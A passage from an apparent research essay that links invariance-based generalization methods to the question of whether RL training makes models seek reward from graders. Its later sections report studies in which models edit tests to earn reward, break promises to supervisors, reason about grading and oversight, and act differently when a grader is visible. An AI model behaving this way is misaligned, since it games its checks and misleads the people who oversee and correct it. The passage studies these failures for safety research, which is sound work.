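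For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the varying features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because it differs from the ideal predictor on very few training examples, at most about four in a million in one version with 100 varying features. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained model, and it is nearly always wrong if the correlations are reversed strongly enough. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. It still extends the problem with constant features to features that vary, because the objective doesn't constrain how the predictor uses values outside the range that the training environments cover.

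### What the practical version misses

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding environments does not fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. They then compared the losses when colour agrees only 10% of the time.

| Method | Loss in the two training environments | Loss with colour reversed |
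|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization, exact constraint | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Invariant risk minimization, zero slopes only | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The zero-slope version depends on colour more than ordinary training does. It predicts 0.96 when shape and colour agree, which is slightly too confident in both training environments. When they disagree, it predicts 0.29 in favour of the shape, but the correct values in the two environments are about 0.38 and 0.5. The two errors cancel in the slope, which is a single number for each environment. The exact constraint would rule them out because it requires the average label to match for every value of the representation. Adding environments where colour agrees more than 72% of the time leads to the same bad solution.

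All three trained predictors still follow the shape in this example, so they make the same yes-or-no decisions but with different confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these proportions, the penalty method and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

Even the exact constraint can lead to the wrong choice when more than one feature satisfies it. In another of their examples, two features have exactly the same relation to the label in every environment, but how often the second is informative depends on a parameter θ. The loss is 0.47 using the first feature and 0.47 + 0.09θ using the second. If θ is negative in all the training environments, the method picks the second feature, which is the worse choice wherever θ is positive. Similarly, a stable proxy and an intended cue can both satisfy the constraint, and the method then picks the one with the lower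 training loss.

The penalty is also sensitive to scale. In *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) tested it on four versions of a regression task. It did better than ordinary training on all four when they drew the true weights from one distribution, but worse on all four when they drew them from a narrower one. They suggest that the method does worse when the right weights are far from the dummy multiplier's value of 1.

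### Protection only where the environments varied

Anchor regression states precisely which changes a method protects against. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a variable A, the anchor, that records where each data point came from, such as the building. They divide a linear model's error into the part that the anchor predicts and the remainder, and minimize

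average (remainder)² + γ × average (part predicted by the anchor)².

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between environments.

They proved that this quantity equals the worst average squared error over a definite set of future shifts. Let M be the matrix that records how far the anchor moves each variable in training. A shift v, which adds a fixed amount to each variable, belongs to the set if

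vvᵀ ⪯ γ·M·E[AAᵀ]·Mᵀ,

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In practice, this means that v must point in a direction in which the anchor moved the data, and that γ limits how far it can go.

One of their examples has a single feature X, which the anchor moves up or down by 1, and a hidden variable that affects both X and the outcome. The table gives the expected squared error when X shifts by different amounts after training.

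| Method | Weight on X | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| True causal effect (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

More protection against shifts reduces accuracy when nothing changes. Setting γ to 5 minimizes the worst-case error for shifts of up to about 2.2, and using the true causal effect is best only if X can shift by any amount.

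If the anchor never moved a variable, that variable's row in M is zero, and the condition above forces its entry in v to be zero for any γ. Floor colour, which was grey in both buildings, is such a variable. Raising γ would guard against larger versions of the differences between the two buildings, but not against a green floor.

Even for features that did vary, the guarantee depends on the directions in which they varied. With only two buildings, the anchor moves the data along a single line. If the second building has both dimmer corridors and narrower doors, the guarantee covers buildings where both features change in the same proportion, but not a building with dim corridors and ordinary doors. Each additional environment adds at most one direction. Rosenfeld and colleagues' count works similarly, since each environment rules out one more way of combining the unstable proxies.

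Anchor regression in this form protects against shifts in averages but not against changes in how strongly a feature predicts the outcome. In Colored MNIST, the average colour and label are the same in both training environments. The anchor therefore predicts none of a linear model's error, and anchor regression gives the same solution as ordinary least squares for any positive γ.

### Adding an information bottleneck

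Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study classification tasks where the intended features contain all the information about the label. They show that invariance alone is not enough in these tasks, even when distribution shifts are suitably restricted. They prove that adding an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation carries, helps with key failures of invariance alone.

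A bottleneck that measures information by entropy does not remove constants, even though they are useless for prediction, because a constant has no entropy. In the five-door building, a representation that contains only the pigeonholes carries 0.72 bits. Adding the lighting, which is split evenly between daylight and lamps, raises this to 1.72 bits without improving predictions, so a bottleneck would remove the lighting. Adding the grey floor instead leaves the total at 0.72 bits. A limit on the representation's variance would also leave the floor in, because a constant has no variance.

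For stable proxies, the result depends on how noisy they are. If the intended cue already determines the label, a proxy that sometimes fails to match the cue adds entropy but no useful information, so the bottleneck favours dropping the proxy. But the red door always matches the pigeonholes in training. A representation built from either or both carries 0.72 bits, so the bottleneck does not favour any of the three.

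### A 2026 test on text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested invariant risk minimization on three text classification tasks: whether a book review is helpful, what a news article is about, and whether a film description is of a thriller or a romance. They created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted words. In the third, they selected examples so that a feature of the text appeared with the label more often than it otherwise would. The shortcut was misleading at test time in all nine combinations of task and method.

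The penalty method beat ordinary training in every combination, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. For example, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2% on the book reviews with inserted words. But accuracy fell by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data, where the shortcut was still useful.

The experiments also varied how much the shortcut's reliability differed between the two environments. Even a small gap often helped, and larger gaps tended to help more. With no gap, the method gave the same result as ordinary training. The shortcut remained strongly predictive throughout, so these results reflect whether the proxy was stable across environments.

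The method also worked with a correlation that occurs naturally in text. In biographies where gender was linked to profession, average accuracy after the link was reversed rose from 43.35% to 78.78% across ten pairs of professions. However, the researchers still resampled the data to make the link 99% reliable in one environment and 80% in the other. Results were weaker when the shortcuts were the names of film actors, which already have associations in a language model. A moderate penalty raised overall test accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%. A stronger penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered overall accuracy to 70.4%.

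These results are more encouraging than most earlier ones. Grunenwald and colleagues note that a large benchmark of natural shifts had found no consistent advantage for the method. Their own experiments were run under favourable conditions: the environments were built to expose the shortcut, and they trained only a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. They caution that larger trainable networks could satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction.

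### When the agent produces its own data

All these methods predict an outcome from data that someone else collected. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. A block MDP is a family of environments that share underlying states and the rules for moving between them but differ in what the agent observes, such as buildings with the same floor plan but different decoration. For certain classes of environments, the paper's method recovers with high probability the features that cause the return (the total future reward).

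The relevant features include indirect as well as direct causes of reward. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains that an agent in this setting needs all the causal ancestors of the return. The robot's battery level has no direct effect on the reward for a delivery, but a robot that ignores it may run out of power halfway down the corridor. If the battery was full on every training run, though, a representation that includes the battery level and one that leaves it out fit the training data equally well, as with the unlocked doors.

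Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the policy affects which features vary. Once the robot always heads for the red door, a method that uses only the robot's recent data can't test whether colour matters. Suau's corridor shows a related case, policy confounding. As the policy improved, location became a more reliable sign that the agent had the key. Location's reliability as a proxy therefore changes between policies, even though it is stable in data from any one of them.

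This suggests treating data from different versions of the policy as different environments. Peters and colleagues allow such a split only if it does not depend on the outcome. Splitting episodes by policy version meets that condition for the rewards within an episode, because the version is fixed before the episode begins, but splitting episodes by how well they went does not. Peters and colleagues also leave open whether their method extends to general feedback, where the outcome influences the features that predict it. An agent that learns from its rewards creates this feedback over the course of training.

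The choice of split also matters in CoinRun. If 2% of the training levels have the coin in a random place and a researcher divides all the levels into two groups at random, about 2% of each group will have a moved coin. Reaching the end of the level will then predict reward equally well in both groups. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise note that random subsets of a dataset do not count as diverse environments. If the researcher instead puts the levels with moved coins in their own group, the end of the level becomes an unstable proxy and an invariance method can reject it. But to make that split, the researcher must already suspect that the coin's position matters, whereas the regret-based methods described earlier do not depend on this suspicion.

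### Verdicts

The table assumes that the intended cue is available and its relation to the outcome is the same in every training environment. For the information bottleneck, the table gives the effect of the bottleneck alone, without the invariance constraint that Ahuja and colleagues combine with it.

| Method | Constant | Unstable proxy | Stable proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no evidence either way | used if it lowers average loss | used if it lowers average loss |
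| Invariant causal prediction | always left out, even if it is a real cause | rejected, given enough data | never selected, but can leave the output empty |
| Matching distributions | passes | passes if its frequencies match across environments | passes if its frequencies match across environments |
| Matching distributions within each label | passes | rejected | passes if its frequencies match within each label |
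| Invariant risk minimization | does not affect its share of the offset | penalized, but several can combine to avoid the penalty | kept, and preferred to the intended cue if it predicts better |
| Anchor regression | no protection if it changes | protected against shifts in its average like those seen in training | no protection if its link to the outcome changes |
| Information bottleneck | costs nothing to keep | removed only if it adds entropy without useful information | removed if noisy and redundant, kept if it always matches the cue |

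## Grading as the relation that stays the same in every environment

Varied training removes many constant features and stops many proxies from correlating with reward. When Bai and colleagues trained an agent in 18 harnesses, it could not rely on any one tool name or message format. But every reinforcement learning environment still has a grader, which assigns the reward and can be a set of unit tests, another model or a person.

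### A constant and a proxy again

Let K be 1 when a grader is present. K equals 1 in every training episode, so like the grey floor it has no variance and therefore no covariance with reward. Let F be 1 when the agent does what the grader rewards. The actions that make F equal 1 differ between tasks, but R = F in all of them.

The cheese in the corner produced a similar pair of features. The cheese's location was constant, and "the mouse is in the corner" matched the reward. Designers could separate that proxy from reward by moving the cheese, but they can't do the same with F, because changing what earns reward also changes what F requires.

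"Do what the grader rewards" therefore has predictive invariance, while the intended goal has it only if the graders are right. For example, the tests in one coding environment might accept every correct solution, while those in another reject a tenth of them.

| Feature of the solution | Average reward, sound tests | Average reward, faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| It is correct | 1 | 0.9 |
| It satisfies the tests | 1 | 1 |

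Invariant causal prediction would reject the first feature and accept the second. A method meant to exclude proxies would here exclude the intended cue.

An agent can satisfy every grader without thinking about any of them, for example by learning a separate habit for each task. Reward-seeking is the narrower case in which the agent reasons about what the grader will reward and acts accordingly, whatever the task.

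### Two ways to do a task

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to ask when training would favour reward-seeking. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. A share p of attempts involve reward-seeking and earn an average reward s, the reward-seeking skill. The rest earn l, the local skill, which consists of habits that work in that environment. The expected reward is

p·s + (1 − p)·l.

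The difference s − l is the skill gap. It could be positive if, say, thinking about hidden tests leads the agent to handle cases it would otherwise miss.

Let Z be 1 on reward-seeking attempts and 0 on others. Then

Cov(Z, R) = p(1 − p)(s − l),

and gradient ascent on the expected reward raises the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to this covariance. Reward-seeking can therefore spread even though the grader never rewards the reasoning itself.

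*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulated policy. Reward depended on an action's quality, and each action either had or lacked a trait that the reward function did not use. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with reward and less common when the correlation was negative. When no available action had the trait, its frequency stayed at zero, as the formula implies for p = 0.

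In *Physics of RL*, each of the two skills also improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it, multiplied by a constant called its learnability. Both can eventually reach the same maximum.

The outcome depends on whether reward-seeking spreads before the local skill catches up. Suppose p starts at 1%, s at 0.9 and l at 0.5. Reward-seeking has a large advantage, but the local skill gets 99% of the practice. If l catches up with s while p is still small, the covariance falls to zero and reward-seeking stops spreading. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with a skill advantage and the local skill improves slowly. It can also do so without that initial advantage if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough.

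### How many environments it takes

Additional environments matter because learning transfers between them. Suppose there are N similar environments, and a fraction C of what the agent learns in one carries over to each of the others. If these contributions add up, the effective learnability is

α·(1 + (N − 1)·C),

where α is the learnability in one environment. With 100 environments, a habit with C = 0.5 grows 50.5 times as fast as it would in one. A local skill with C = 0.001 improves only 1.1 times as fast.

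In a simple case, the habit of reward-seeking transfers completely and the two skills don't transfer at all. Every α is 1, and s starts at 0.9. The table shows roughly how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to make up half of all attempts by the time the local skill catches up.

| Share of reward-seeking at the start | Local skill starts at 0.5 | Local skill starts at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
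| 1% | 60 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 570 | 1,400 |
| 0.01% | 5,700 | 14,000 |

With clearly fewer environments than this, the local skill overtakes reward-seeking, which then declines. *Physics of RL* calls the threshold the critical diversity. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start raises the threshold about tenfold, so plotting the threshold against initial rarity on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The post's own simulations also gave roughly straight lines, including when the environments differed in their starting skills and in how similar they were to each other.

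The absolute numbers depend on the learnabilities and transfer rates chosen for the example, so they are weak evidence about real models. The direction of the effect also depends on what transfers. If local skills transferred better than reward-seeking, adding environments could favour the local skills.

In the worked example, total training grows with the number of environments. If a company instead splits a fixed amount of training among N environments, each local skill gets 1/N of the practice, while a habit that transfers completely still benefits from all the training. A short run may end before reward-seeking becomes common, but the local skills will also be less developed.

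Testing such arguments requires measurements from real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common, and checks it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

### Assumptions and objections

Real attempts don't fall neatly into two kinds, and reward-seeking is probably not a single quantity. The model also assumes that transfers add up, that the agent trains on all environments in parallel, and that ordinary practice at a task doesn't help with reward-seeking attempts at it. *Physics of RL* says this last assumption is probably quite unrealistic. Relaxing it would make reward-seeking easier to reach, because an agent that thinks about the grader still has to write working code.

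One commenter on the post objects that its model ignores how hard skills are to learn. Accounting for that difficulty could make reward-seeking either more or less likely. If reward-seeking is one general strategy that replaces hundreds of local skills, it is easier to learn than all of them, and training might settle on it however rare it was at the start. But if reward-seeking only works on top of local skills, there is little benefit to learning both.

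According to the same reply, arithmetic also generalizes across environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. The argument from diversity therefore applies to any skill that transfers, including careful reading and checking one's work. It supports expecting reward-seeking in particular only if thinking about the grader earns reward that those skills don't.

A toy model from the research group Geodesic shows what happens when it earns nothing extra. Suppose a model can complete a task with either of two motives, helping the user or pleasing the grader, and both earn the same reward. A third way of thinking usually fails. Gradient ascent changes each option's log-odds score in proportion to

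(how often the model uses it) × (its reward − the average reward).

The two successful motives have the same second factor, so the one that starts out more common gets larger updates and its lead grows. If helping the user starts at 6% and pleasing the grader at 3%, helping the user comes to dominate. Reward-seeking need not arise, even though it fits every training episode perfectly.

Geodesic also modelled unequal rewards, with honest work earning 0.8 on average and cheating earning 1. A model with a good starting point could then learn honest work first, but enough further training moved it to cheating. Geodesic modelled only one task and left open the effect of training on many. Together, the two models suggest that sound graders and a well-behaved starting model could prevent reward-seeking, and that faulty graders make it much more likely.

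### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

A reward-seeker and a model that cares about the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the designers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs about the grader. They used four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

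The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. A second copy of the checkpoint learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

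rate of the style when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't.

The grader's and users' preferences must conflict because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership and between the grader and a fictional EU law, and compared those parties with one another. The conflicts were over neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

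On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

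| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the same 87% rate before it saw any documents, so they did not create its dishonesty. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed its developers preferred a finished task.

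### Was diversity the cause?

These results are good evidence that the o3 run made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They don't show that varied environments caused this, because the researchers did not test the effect of changing the environments. A later checkpoint has had more training of every kind and is more capable, so it may be better at working out what a grader wants. The researchers checked several other explanations, including longer reasoning and better absorption of the documents, and found that none adequately accounted for the trend. But those checks tested whether reward-seeking increased, not which part of the training increased it.

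Other evidence suggests that training can increase reward-seeking without much diversity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models on coding tasks where they could earn reward by editing the tests. The average grader gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This fits the single-environment version of the toy model, where a skill gap can be enough to increase reward-seeking if the local skill improves slowly.

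Successful cheating doesn't seem to be necessary either. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that, during the same o3 run, the model reasoned more and more about grading and oversight in tests of both capabilities and alignment. In one test, this reasoning increased even though the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Yet the observed rate of successful cheating in the training environments remained very low.

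A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same total compute and equally reliable graders, and then compare the copies' grader gaps. Without such an experiment, environment diversity is a plausible cause supported by a theoretical argument.

The increase may also be specific to certain runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, but the effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents did not change its beliefs enough. Still, reinforcement learning evidently does not always produce a measurable increase. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise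 says it is far from certain that such motives will arise, and describes reward-seeking as only one of several motives that training could favour equally.

### Behaviour after training

Even a model that seeks reward may behave well. *Physics of RL* suggests in a reply that where there is no grader, the model might ask what a good grader would reward and do that. The danger is that training provides no evidence about this case, because K was always 1.

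In an Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading it was no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that its work would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. This looks like conditionalization on the grader's presence. It could also be ordinary reward-seeking, since a model can only try to please a grader it believes exists.

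Later training can improve a model's behavior in one test and worsen it in another. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late o3 checkpoint with the released model. In a test where the model was under pressure to falsify logs, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where high scores would block the model's deployment, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model improved in the first test because it had better motives or because it no longer wrote down such reasoning.

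Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI researchers devoted a small share of a model's training to traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some for reward hacking. Transfer between environments, which makes reward-seeking grow in the toy model, helped the intended traits here.

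Released models cheat at widely different rates. In Gray Swan results reported by TechRadar, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and several other companies' models in 10% or more. A low rate doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that expects a grader to penalize cheating has reason not to cheat. Thinking about graders also doesn't always make a model behave better when tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* found that models that often reasoned about grading and oversight respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests.
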